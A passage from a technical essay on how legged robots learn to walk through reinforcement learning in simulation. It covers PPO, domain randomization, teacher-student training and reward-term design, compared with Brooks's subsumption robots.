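If the critic estimated 50 for the previous state, the robot then earned a reward of 1, and the critic estimates 52 for the new state, the advantage is $1 + 0.99 \times 52 - 50 = 2.48$. OBELIX's Q-learning used a similar comparison to correct its value estimates. Most projects combine these comparisons over several steps. The critic learns at the same time by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

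The critic can use information that the real robot lacks, because the critic is used only during training. Wang and colleagues gave theirs 13 extra numbers, including the robot's true forward speed, its mass, and the force of any push.

### The clipped update

A batch of experience is reliable only for policies similar to the one that produced it, and a large update can ruin a working gait. Schulman and colleagues addressed this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Their method, PPO, compares the new policy with the old one through the ratio

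$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose an action had an advantage of 2 and the new policy has already made it 1.5 times as likely. The unclipped product is 3, but the clipped one is $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays there however much more likely the action becomes, so this action gives the optimizer no reason to go further.

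Taking the minimum also lets the optimizer correct mistakes. If an action's advantage was −2 and the new policy has mistakenly made the action 1.5 times as likely, the two products are −3 and −2.4. The minimum is −3, which still changes with the ratio, so the optimizer can make the action less likely again. Because of these limits, PPO can safely take several optimization steps on each batch.

Seo and colleagues call PPO the de facto standard for training robots in simulation, although they trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes with alternative methods that reuse older experience. How a robot learns to walk depends on the algorithm as well as the reward function. In *FastTD3* (2025), Seo's group trained PPO and one of those alternatives with the same reward function and got notably different gaits.

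### One step on the real robot

Engineers copy the finished network to the robot without the reward function, and normally without the critic or the random variation. Every 20 milliseconds, the T1's software collects the 47 numbers, passes them through the network once, adds the 12 outputs to the default pose and sends the resulting targets to the motors. The pass through the network takes less than a millisecond.

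The T1 doesn't compare several possible actions in this cycle and pick the best. In that respect it is more purely reactive than OBELIX, which compared the stored values of five actions before each move. It differs even more from a robot under model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the robot to predict its motion over a short period, chooses the best commands for that period, and repeats the calculation with fresh readings. The humanoid that stepped at 1.9 Hz has been controlled with both methods. Its learned policy made one 3.2-millisecond pass 50 times a second, while the MPC controller solved an optimization problem 500 times a second. The policy could stand still and start stepping when somebody pushed the robot, but the MPC controller had to keep stepping to cope with pushes.

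Engineers can also use a planner during training and then remove it. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026), an MPC controller guides a humanoid's training, but the finished policy runs without it.

### From a kick to a command

Suppose somebody kicks a Go1 from the right. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use a stiffness $k_p$ of 20 and a damping $k_d$ of 0.5, and multiply the network's outputs by 0.2 before adding them to the standing angles. The remaining numbers in this example are illustrative.

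The trunk tips left, over the left front leg. The inertial sensor reports that it is rolling at 1 radian per second and has leaned about 12 degrees, which makes the sideways part of the gravity reading 0.2. The trunk's motion has pushed the leg's hip joint 0.1 radians inward from its standing angle, and the joint is still moving inward at 1 radian per second. If outward is positive, the angle is −0.1 and the speed −1. The target is still the standing angle, so the motor controller already resists:

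$$\tau = 20 \times (0 - (-0.1)) - 0.5 \times (-1) = 2.5 \text{ newton-meters outward}$$

The network then receives the new readings. Its output depends on all 48 of its inputs, but suppose that near this posture the hip output comes to 1.0 times the roll rate plus 2.5 times the sideways gravity reading. That gives $1.0 \times 1 + 2.5 \times 0.2 = 1.5$, which the software scales to a target 0.3 radians outward. The torque becomes

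$$\tau = 20 \times (0.3 - (-0.1)) - 0.5 \times (-1) = 8.5 \text{ newton-meters outward}$$

The motor now pushes the leg outward more than three times as hard, toward a wider stance on the side where the robot is falling. If the target stayed at 0.3 and the joint reached 0.25 while moving outward at 2 radians per second, the torque would be $20 \times 0.05 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, so the motor would stop pushing before the joint reached the target. In practice, the network would have sent several new targets by then.

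No step in this calculation classifies the event as a kick or compares possible recoveries. It is much like Allen's lowest layer, which computed a sum of forces from sonar distances and used it to turn the robot. But Brooks chose Allen's formula by hand, while training finds the equivalents of the 1.0 and the 2.5.

Real robots recover this way. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their Go1 three times, harder each time, and it stumbled but didn't fall. When Wang and colleagues dropped a 10-kilogram weight onto the T1 from a meter away, the robot shifted its footing and regained a stable gait within a few steps. These tests are too small to establish a failure rate, but they show that a robot can recover from a substantial push without a planner in its program.

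### The joystick as a goal

The commanded velocity complicates the comparison with Brooks's robots. It is three identifiable numbers that stand for an outcome, and changing them changes what the robot does. It meets the definition of an explicit goal representation, except that it comes from outside the network. The network does not set the command or determine when the robot has gone far enough. Allen's Avoid module was in the same position when it received headings from Pathplan, so the T1 resembles Allen with a person in place of the top layer.

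Policies differ in how directly they can use such a target. The T1's network receives no measurement of its forward speed, although it might infer the speed from the joint readings. The reward function compares commanded and actual speed during training, but no hand-written code on the robot does. The Go1's network receives an estimate of its velocity alongside the command and could learn to compare the two. Flores Alvarez and colleagues command a posture as well as a velocity, and their software subtracts the commanded joint angles from the actual ones before the network receives either, so the inputs include an explicit goal and the distance from it.

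### Memory shorter than Herbert's

The T1's network keeps much less than Herbert's three seconds of internal state. Its only memory is its own previous output, while the software keeps the phase of the gait clock. The policy of Flores Alvarez and colleagues receives three successive frames of readings in place of a direct measurement of joint speed. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used ten frames, covering about a fifth of a second, for a later T1 policy that both walks and runs.

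Such a short memory is consistent with Brooks's approach, since his own robots had timers and internal states. How a network uses its memory matters more than how far back the memory goes. Wang and colleagues describe other methods in which a network infers hidden conditions from its recent history and adapts to them, which is closer to modeling the world than anything Herbert did.

### One network in place of layers

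The policy departs most clearly from Brooks in having no separately tested layers. A single network controls the 270-gram robot as it walks upright, walks upside down, and repositions its legs during a fall. The robot resumed walking after 24 of 30 drops. Engineers had previously given a larger robot, ANYmal, separate policies for recovering from falls. Flores Alvarez and colleagues did not need separate policies, although a hand-written rule still switches the target posture when the robot turns over.

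They did introduce the difficulties in stages, starting with small disturbances to an upright robot, then sideways drops, and finally drops from up to half a meter in any orientation. This looks like Brooks's advice to add one competence at a time. But Brooks never altered a finished layer, while each new stage of training changes the same weights that produced the earlier skills. Because the policy has no separate landing module, engineers who find a fault in the landing have to change the training and then check the walking again.

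The PD controllers still form a separate layer below the network. If the network's outputs were all zero, the controllers would hold the robot's joints near the standing pose, much as Allen could still avoid obstacles without its upper layers.

| | Subsumption robots | Learned walking policies |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Allen's top layer held a target angle and distance; Herbert had no state for its destination | A person supplies a target velocity; the reward function stays in training |
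| Plans | No module compared future courses of action | The program contains no planner, and each pass gives one set of joint targets |
| Memory | States and timers, with a three-second limit in Herbert | The previous output and a gait clock, or a fraction of a second of readings |
| Modularity | Engineers built, tested and froze one layer at a time | One network sits above separately designed motor controllers |
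| Source of design | Engineers wrote the modules and their connections | Engineers choose the inputs, rewards and training conditions; optimization sets the weights |

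## Does training in simulation break Brooks's rule of working in the real world?

The walking policies described above were trained in simulation, which Brooks distrusted. In *Intelligence without Representation*, he argued that a designer who tests a robot in any simplified world can easily build a module that relies on some simplification without noticing. The designer then fits other modules to that one, and the whole robot ends up depending on the simplified world. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks applied the worry to programs evolved on simulated robots. He called it a "near certainty" that programs that worked well in simulation would fail completely on real robots, because real sensors and motors behave so differently.

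Optimization makes this problem worse. A human designer relies on a simulator's simplifications by accident, but an optimizer keeps any behavior that scores well, even if it works only because of an error in the simulator.

### Robots that exploited the noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, at the University of Sussex, tested Brooks's warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They evolved small neural networks to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across with eight infrared sensors. Their program scored many networks in simulation and bred new ones from the better scorers, with random changes. Like reinforcement learning, this method searches for behavior that scores well, so it can exploit a simulator's errors in the same way.

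They built the simulator from measurements of the real robot and ran it with no noise, with the noise level they had measured, and with double that level. For each of two tasks, they did five runs at each noise level. They then copied the evolved networks to the real robot and gave a score out of 10 for how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
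|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were subjective and each average covers only five networks, so the individual failures are more informative. One network evolved without noise circled the simulated room forever by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and hit things, because the network did not use the sensors on one side. Another network, evolved to seek light with too much noise, drove forward only when both light sensors gave a strong enough signal. In simulation, this happened when the exaggerated noise pushed the readings up. There was less noise in the real world, so the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

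Brooks's worry was therefore justified, but the simulator with realistic noise often worked well. Jakobi and colleagues cautioned that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and expected their approach to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

### A maze simulator without a junction

Two years later, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a way to train controllers without an accurate simulation. A controller can learn to exploit noise that is always present, so Jakobi changed the simulation between trials as well as adding noise during them. If a feature of the simulation differs unpredictably from one trial to the next, only controllers that ignore it score well every time. The designer has to identify the few interactions the task needs, model those roughly,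 and vary them a little. Everything else can be wrong, as long as it varies so much that controllers can't score well by relying on it.

Jakobi tried this on a maze in which a Khepera robot drove down a corridor past a lamp on one side and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. His simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no T-junction. At the end of the first corridor, the program rotated the simulated robot by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. This put a solid wall behind the robot, where a real junction has an opening. The program therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. It also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 centimeters.

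The evolved network had ten neurons and succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Evolving it took about four hours of computing and would have taken over 17 months on a physical robot.

Another of Jakobi's experiments can be compared with training in the real world. His colleagues had evolved controllers on a physical robot with a camera, which had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. This took about 36 hours, and the best controllers were around 80 percent reliable. They failed if somebody opened the laboratory's blinds during the day. Jakobi's simulator assumed only that the shapes looked brighter than the black walls, and varied how the brightness changed within those limits. His controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials under flashing lamps, under which the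 earlier controllers had failed completely.

Jakobi had also switched to a different kind of network because the original kind couldn't cope with so much variation, so the result wasn't due to the simulator alone. But the earlier controllers show that a real laboratory can be a simplified world too. They had come to depend on its lighting, much as the Khepera had come to depend on perfect right angles. Testing in the real world protects against this only if conditions vary enough during the tests.

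### Domain randomization

Modern robot training uses much the same idea under the name domain randomization. Before each simulated trial, the program draws a new set of physical properties $\xi$, which may include the friction of the ground, the robot's mass, the delay between a command and the movement, and the shape of the terrain. Training then maximizes the average reward over all these worlds:

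$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \xi\right]\right]$$

Here $p(\xi)$ describes the conditions the engineers chose and how often each one comes up.

Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 100 when the friction coefficient is above 0.8 and only 10 when it is lower, because the robot slips. A more careful gait earns 80 on every floor. If every simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.9, training favors the fast gait. If the coefficient varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, the fast gait works on a third of the floors and averages 40, so training favors the careful gait.

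The careful gait is slower on good floors. A policy with some memory can do better by adjusting its gait if its recent sensor readings indicate what kind of floor it is on. Researchers at ETH Zurich used this approach to get a robot to walk outside the laboratory.

### A teacher that knows the terrain

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk over rough ground using only its joint sensors and an inertial sensor. When they gave a network 0.4 seconds of these readings and trained it directly by reinforcement learning, it never learned to balance and walk on the simulated terrain.

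They therefore trained two networks in turn. The first, the teacher, received information from the simulator that a real robot lacks: the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the forces on the feet, the friction, and any outside push. Part of the teacher compressed this information into a list of numbers $\bar{l}$. The rest combined $\bar{l}$ with ordinary sensor readings to produce an action $\bar{a}$. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning and used it only in simulation.

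The other network, the student, received two seconds of sensor readings in place of the hidden information. It learned by imitation, which meant reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a} - a)^2 + (\bar{l} - l)^2$$

where $a$ and $l$ are the student's own versions of the teacher's outputs. The first term rewards choosing the teacher's action. The second pushes the student to recover from its joint history what the teacher computed from the terrain itself. This is possible because the ground affects the joints. A leg that stops early in its swing has probably hit something, for instance. During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the right answers, so the student also practiced recovering from its own mistakes.

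The program kept adjusting the terrain to the robot's ability. It favored hills, steps and stairs on which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 meters per second between 50 and 90 percent of the time. Teachers trained on terrain drawn evenly from the whole range did clearly worse, because they often fell before learning much.

Engineers still wrote part of the controller by hand, a generator that moved each foot up and down in a trot at a base rate of 1.25 steps per second. The network adjusted the timing and the foot positions.

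### Mud, snow and a hidden step

Lee and colleagues trained the student network only on rigid simulated ground, but it walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without retuning. In a forest, they compared it with an earlier controller based on a hand-built model of the robot. The learned controller averaged 0.45 meters per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the older one averaged 0.20 on both. It also used about a third less mechanical energy per meter on moss and a quarter less in mud. These figures overstate the older controller's performance because they exclude the times when it fell and a person had to reset it. The learned controller never fell in these comparisons. It also controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions at an underground robotics competition without a failure.

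Indoors, the robot climbed steps up to 13.4 centimeters high while carrying 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its own weight, though its training had never included such a load. The test had ten trials at each step height. The older controller couldn't climb any of the steps with the load.

The robot also developed a reflex nobody had programmed. When a front foot caught on the edge of a step, the robot lifted that foot higher on the next swing. The left front foot normally rose 12.9 centimeters but rose up to 22.5 centimeters after catching. Engineers usually write such reflexes by hand and trigger them with a contact sensor in the foot. ANYmal's reflex worked even when the obstacle hit the middle of the shin.

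Robots whose networks received only the latest 20 milliseconds of readings often failed when their hind legs reached a step, while those with longer histories lifted their hind legs higher in advance. The longer histories made little difference on smooth slopes.

To find out what the student's network retained from its history, Lee and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the hidden information from its internal activity. The decoder recovered which feet were on the ground and the rough shape of the terrain, along with an estimate of uncertainty. When a foot struck a step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose and became more uncertain. The uncertainty remained high after the robot had climbed up.

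The team took this as a strong sign that the policy builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it. The evidence that it builds one is good, though the training partly explains this, since the loss function pushed the student to reproduce the teacher's summary of the terrain. The evidence that it uses the representation is weaker. The team showed that the commanded foot height was sensitive to joint readings from the moment of collision, so the network uses that part of its history, but they didn't alter the decoded terrain inside the network to see whether the foot responded.

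ANYmal could only trot, and it would walk off a cliff if commanded to. A later ANYmal controller, in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), could sense the terrain ahead, but its training still began with a teacher that had perfect information. *CTS* (2024) trained teacher and student at the same time, and its blind policies worked on two-legged robots and on four-legged robots of different sizes.

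### OpenAI's robot hand

Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking in some ways, because fingers constantly make and break contact with whatever they hold. In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until it matched a requested orientation. A policy trained with randomized physics and sensor noise typically reached 13 orientations in a row on the real hand before it dropped the block or ran out of time, while one trained without randomization typically reached none.

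The following year, OpenAI used the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Training started in a single simulated world and widened the range of each physical property whenever the policy performed well enough in the current range. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in only about 20 percent of attempts. A conventional search algorithm computed which faces to turn, and the network controlled the hand's movements.

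Both results support Brooks's diagnosis. The policy trained in one fixed world depended on that world and failed outside it, as he predicted. But the results also count against his pessimism about simulated training, because much of the improvement came from adding variety to the simulator.

### Transfer in 2025

Simulation-trained robots have become much more athletic since then. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, reported in a review of its 2025 work that policies trained in simulation raised the top speed of the four-legged robot Spot from 1.7 to 5.2 meters per second. Another policy learned from human motion recordings and about 150 million simulator runs, then worked on the humanoid robot Atlas without any physical practice.

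The same review reports that policies which perform perfectly in simulation "often fail on hardware". It gives no failure rate, but the admission is more credible because an institute reviewing its own year has reason to emphasize its successes. Randomization alone wasn't enough for the institute's jumping bicycle robot. The team randomized the robot's mass, its motor strength and the ground friction, but also dropped the robot to measure how its wheels bounced and modeled its power system from battery voltage to motor torque. They then repeatedly trained the policy in simulation, tested it on the robot and changed the rewards.

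The physical robot therefore remains part of the training process, but it affects learning less directly. Genghis and OBELIX learned on their own bodies, and each real success or failure changed what they had learned. A real failure of the bicycle robot changed what the engineers did next, but the network's weights changed only when they retrained it in the simulator.

### Where the world model went

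Simulation arguably brings back the central world model that Brooks removed. A simulator is a three-dimensional model of the world, and training uses it billions of times. ANYmal's teacher policy, for example, received terrain heights directly from the simulator. On this reading, the finished robot can work without such a model only because it was trained with one, which undercuts Brooks's view that complete models are unobtainable and unnecessary.

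But these simulators were far from complete. ANYmal's simulator had no mud and Jakobi's had no junction, yet both robots coped with them in the real world. Brooks's claim about models also concerned what a robot needs while it acts. On a mountain trail, ANYmal has no simulator to consult and discovers the height of a step by hitting it, which is a fairly literal case of using the world as its own model. Its two seconds of sensor history would even have met the three-second limit that Herbert's designers set. The decoded terrain complicates this comparison, but an estimate of the ground around the feet is closer to the partial, task-specific models that Brooks accepted in 1991 than to the central model he rejected.

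Training in simulation counts against Brooks's advice about method more than against his account of how a robot can act. He wanted engineers to test the whole physical robot at every stage. Lee and colleagues did most of the work in a simulator and produced a robot that crossed ground earlier published controllers could not handle. Brooks's "near certainty" of failure was too strong, at least for walking. But he was right about why failures happen, and randomization works because it addresses that cause.

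Engineers can't vary a property in simulation that nobody thought to include. Jakobi had to know which parts of his maze simulator were wrong before he could make them unreliable, and the bicycle robot's builders had to realize that wheel bounce mattered. Engineers still find many of these omissions by running the physical robot and watching it fail.

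## How much of a learned behavior do engineers write into the reward?

When the RAI Institute's jumping bicycle failed on hardware, its builders changed the rewards as well as the simulator. Each term in a reward function can encode some of an engineer's knowledge about moving well, so the careful design that Brooks thought unavoidable may have shifted from the robot's wiring to its reward function.

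### Nine terms for a walking robot

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used a single reward function with nine terms to train the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles.

| Term | What training scores | Weight | Fault it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | $\phi(\mathbf{v}^*_{xy}-\mathbf{v}_{xy})$ | 1 | Standing still, or moving at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction |
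| Turn tracking | $\phi(\omega^*_z-\omega_z)$ | 0.5 | Turning too much or too little |
| Vertical speed | $-v_z^2$ | 4 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch | $-\lVert\boldsymbol{\omega}_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 | Rocking |
| Joint motion | $-\lVert\ddot{\mathbf{q}}\rVert^2-\lVert\dot{\mathbf{q}}\rVert^2$ | 0.001 | Fast, jerky joints |
| Torque | $-\lVert\boldsymbol{\tau}\rVert^2$ | 0.00002 | Straining the motors |
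| Action rate | $-\lVert\dot{\mathbf{q}}^*\rVert^2$ | 0.25 | Sudden changes in the joint targets |
| Collisions | $-n$ | 0.001 | Hitting things with the knees or shanks, or stubbing a foot |
| Foot air time | $\sum_f (t_{\text{air},f}-0.5)$ | 2 | Short, shuffling steps |

An asterisk marks a commanded or target value. The trunk has velocity $\mathbf{v}$ and rotation rate $\boldsymbol{\omega}$, the joints have angles $\mathbf{q}$ and torques $\boldsymbol{\tau}$, $n$ is the number of collisions, and $t_{\text{air},f}$ is how many seconds foot $f$ has been off the ground. The function $\phi(x)=\exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/0.25)$ equals 1 for a perfect match, 0.78 if the speed is off by 0.25 meters per second, and 0.02 if it is off by 1 meter per second.

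Training multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, so perfect speed tracking earns a reward of 1 per second. Comparing weights alone doesn't show which terms matter most, because the terms have different units. If each of the 12 motors produces 20 newton-meters, the squared torques add up to 4,800, but the tiny weight on this term reduces the penalty to about 0.1 per second, a tenth of the reward for perfect speed tracking.

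Only the two tracking terms describe the task. The others correct faults in how a policy might do it, and Rudin and colleagues added the air-time term because longer steps look better. Researchers still use tables like this. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots that also handle objects, uses the same weights for its tracking terms, 1 for speed and 0.5 for turning.

No reward term in the table specifies a gait. The policies always ended up trotting anyway, so the trot came from the robot's body and the physics. But they often dragged a leg or carried the trunk too high or too low, and the team had to adjust the terms' weights to get a trot fit for the real robot.

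The same reward function worked unchanged on another version of ANYmal and on an ANYmal carrying an arm. For the smaller Unitree A1, the team had to reduce the torque penalties. The two-legged robot Cassie walked only after the team added a reward for standing on one foot. That reward comes close to describing the behavior, since walking is largely standing on one foot and then the other.

### When a step beats a shuffle

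A single reward term can determine which of two gaits a policy learns. In the following example, the numbers are illustrative except for the weights and the half-second threshold. Suppose a person commands a speed of 0.8 meters per second, and training applies the air-time term each time a foot lands.

One policy makes a four-legged robot shuffle, with each foot spending 0.1 seconds in the air and 0.1 seconds on the ground, so the robot makes 20 foot landings a second. Another policy takes proper steps, with each foot spending 0.4 seconds in the air and 0.4 on the ground, which makes 5 landings a second. The shuffling policy follows the commanded speed a little better, with an error of 0.1 meters per second compared with 0.15 for the stepping policy. It also moves more gently, so it loses less reward to the penalties on bouncing and torque.

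| Reward per second | Shuffle | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Penalties on motion and torque | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Total without air time | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Air time | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| Total with air time | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The air-time term is $20 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times (0.1-0.5) = -0.32$ for the shuffle and $5 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times (0.4-0.5) = -0.02$ for the step. Training favors the shuffle without this term and the step with it. The engineer never specified which leg to move or how high to lift it.

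A leg that drags along the ground never lands, so it receives no penalty under this rule. A reward term that removes one fault can leave a closely related one in place, and the engineer may discover this only by watching the trained robot.

### Shaping rewards and what they guarantee

Engineers also add rewards to speed up learning, as Matarić did with her progress estimators. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such an addition leaves the best policy unchanged. The engineer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a function that gives every state a score. For a robot traveling to a goal, the potential might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. Training then adds

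$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a long trial, these additions cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The positive part of each step's added reward cancels the negative part of the next, leaving only the score of the starting state. Every policy that starts there receives the same total added reward, so the addition can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this unless the engineer knows more about the task. The guarantee doesn't ensure that training finds the best policy, and a badly chosen potential can still slow training down.

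Most locomotion terms fall outside this guarantee. After each stride, a walking robot's posture and speed are roughly what they were before, so a potential-based term adds up to almost zero over the stride and can't make one steady gait better than another. A torque penalty lowers the reward on every stride, because it depends on what the motors do rather than on the difference between two states' scores. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of the two kinds of reward for humanoid walking, likewise describes direct rewards as adding a term's current value at every moment and potential-based ones as rewarding only improvement.

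Rudin and colleagues' corrective terms are all of the direct kind, which suits their purpose. A robot can move at a commanded speed in many ways, and engineers want the penalties to change which of these is best. Training therefore optimizes for the torque and air-time terms too, so engineers who add them are redefining the task as well as helping the robot learn it.

### A circling bicycle and tapping feet

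Adding rewards without the guarantee can produce unintended behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the rider for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters near its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) reproduces in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

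Suppose the rider gets a reward of 1 for each meter it moves toward a distant goal and no penalty for moving away. A lap with a radius of 20 meters brings the bicycle about 40 meters closer and then takes it 40 meters back, for a total reward of about 40, so the rider can keep gaining reward by circling. If it also lost 1 for each meter of retreat, as a potential based on distance would require (ignoring discounting), the total for each lap would be zero.

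A policy can also learn unwanted behavior because engineers left a penalty out of the reward. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated A1, a four-legged robot, to move at a set speed without falling. When they removed the penalty on energy use, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly on the ground. The tapping moved the simulated robot forward, but the researchers warn that it can burn out real motors and does not transfer to the physical robot.

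An engineer writing a walking module by hand would be unlikely to choose tapping, so would not need a rule against it. Engineers who use an optimizer have to penalize or forbid behavior they would never have considered. Many terms in a reward table were probably added because someone saw a robot do the behavior they penalize.

### Taking terms out again

If engineers specify a behavior through the reward, removing a reward term should change that behavior. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they retrain the policy without one component. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an example. The Go2-W has wheels on its legs, so it can roll or lift its feet. The paper introduces two reward terms. One suppresses oscillation by scoring how abruptly the difference between consecutive actions changes. The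 other, judging by its name, concerns how unevenly the legs share the effort.

With the revised versions of both reward terms, the robot lifted its feet. When the researchers restored the earlier versions of both, the robot rolled in all three training runs. Restoring only the earlier oscillation term gave one robot that rolled and two runs that collapsed, while restoring only the earlier effort term left the foot-lifting in place. Three runs is a small sample, but the contrast is consistent.

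This only partly supports the idea of a hidden designer. The reward clearly determined the gait, but a penalty on oscillation doesn't describe lifting a foot. The researchers needed an ablation to find out which of their choices had caused the foot-lifting, whereas in Brooks's robots someone could identify the module that lifted the leg.

Other engineers write the gait into the reward. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) penalizes a four-legged robot when diagonally opposite feet spend different amounts of time on the ground or in the air, which amounts to defining a trot. When the robot walks on three legs, another formula imposes a bouncing gait with a cycle of 0.4 seconds. ANYmal trotted without such a term, so engineers don't always need to write the gait into the reward.

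Reward terms that specify how the feet should move may contribute less than one would expect. The four-legged robots in *PGTT* (2025) earn a reward for moving each foot in time with a set rhythm. Removing that reward lowered their success rate on 7-centimeter stairs from 83.4 to 75.5 percent. Removing a penalty on foot contact instead lowered it only to 82.6 percent.

Hand-written gait rewards can hinder learning. *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) trained a six-legged robot on increasingly difficult ground. With only basic rewards, the robot learned to cross some terrain, though often with unnatural movements. When the researchers added a hand-set gait reward, it hardly progressed to harder terrain. Rewarding the robot for moving much as it had earlier on flat ground worked better, unless the researchers weighted that reward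 too heavily.

Engineers describe reward design as trial and error. *No More Marching* (2025) calls reward design critical to any learned walking system, and *OmniRetarget* (2025) describes the tuning of corrective terms for humanoids as "tedious and fragile". These remarks come from engineers introducing alternatives, who have reason to stress the difficulty, and they don't measure how much work the tuning takes. But they fit with the dragging legs that Rudin and colleagues had to tune away.

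### Hurdles in place of instructions

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, tested whether a varied world can do the work of a detailed reward. They trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses with gaps, hurdles, walls and platforms, and generated a new course for every trial. The reward for the four-legged body was

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2$$

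where $v_x$ is forward speed, $n_z$ runs from 1 when the body is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector of motor commands. The formula contains nothing about jumping or turning. The body nevertheless learned to jump across gaps, to climb over some obstacles, and to walk around those it couldn't climb.

A two-legged walker that could move only forward, backward, up and down learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. Its reward discouraged crouching by penalizing any difference between the torso's height above the feet and a standard value of 1.2. Lowering the torso by 0.5 from that height reduced the reward by 0.5 at each step, while moving forward at a speed of 1 added 10. Crouching was therefore worthwhile when the terrain included a low platform that the walker could not pass upright.

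Engineers still had to design the terrain, and the walker learned faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually than on courses that mixed high and low ones. A policy improves only if it sometimes clears an obstacle by accident, which almost never happens if all the hurdles are tall.

In the experiments by Heess and colleagues, the humanoid's gaits varied a great deal from run to run and depended on details such as the reward function and the rule for ending a trial. Some gaits worked but looked ridiculous. The researchers also split the network into one part for the body and one for the terrain, which greatly sped up learning. Every experiment took place in simulation, where the only penalty for tapping feet would be the small one on motor commands, so the results can't show that a simple reward is enough for a physical robot.

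### Three gaits from one energy penalty

Fu and colleagues did put their policies on a real robot. Their reward can be written as

$$r = \underbrace{-20\,\lvert v_x - v^*\rvert - v_y^2 - \omega_{\text{yaw}}^2}_{\text{go straight at speed } v^*}\ \underbrace{-\,0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}^{\top}\dot{\mathbf{q}}}_{\text{energy}}\ \underbrace{+\,20\,v^*}_{\text{survival}}$$

The energy term multiplies each motor's torque by its joint's speed, which gives mechanical power. The survival bonus exactly cancels the penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot scores zero and one that walks efficiently scores more. Without the bonus, the robot would score below zero at almost every moment, and a policy could score higher by making the robot fall over, which ends the trial.

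The team trained separate policies for three speeds with the same reward weights, and no term in the reward involved the feet. At 0.375 meters per second the robot walked, putting down one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The physical A1 used the same sequences of footfalls.

The explanation is that each gait is economical only within a certain range of speeds. Fu and colleagues confirmed this with a conventional controller that they forced to walk, trot or bounce at various speeds. The pattern also resembles that of animals. Biologists compare gaits across body sizes using the Froude number,

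$$F = \frac{v^2}{gh}$$

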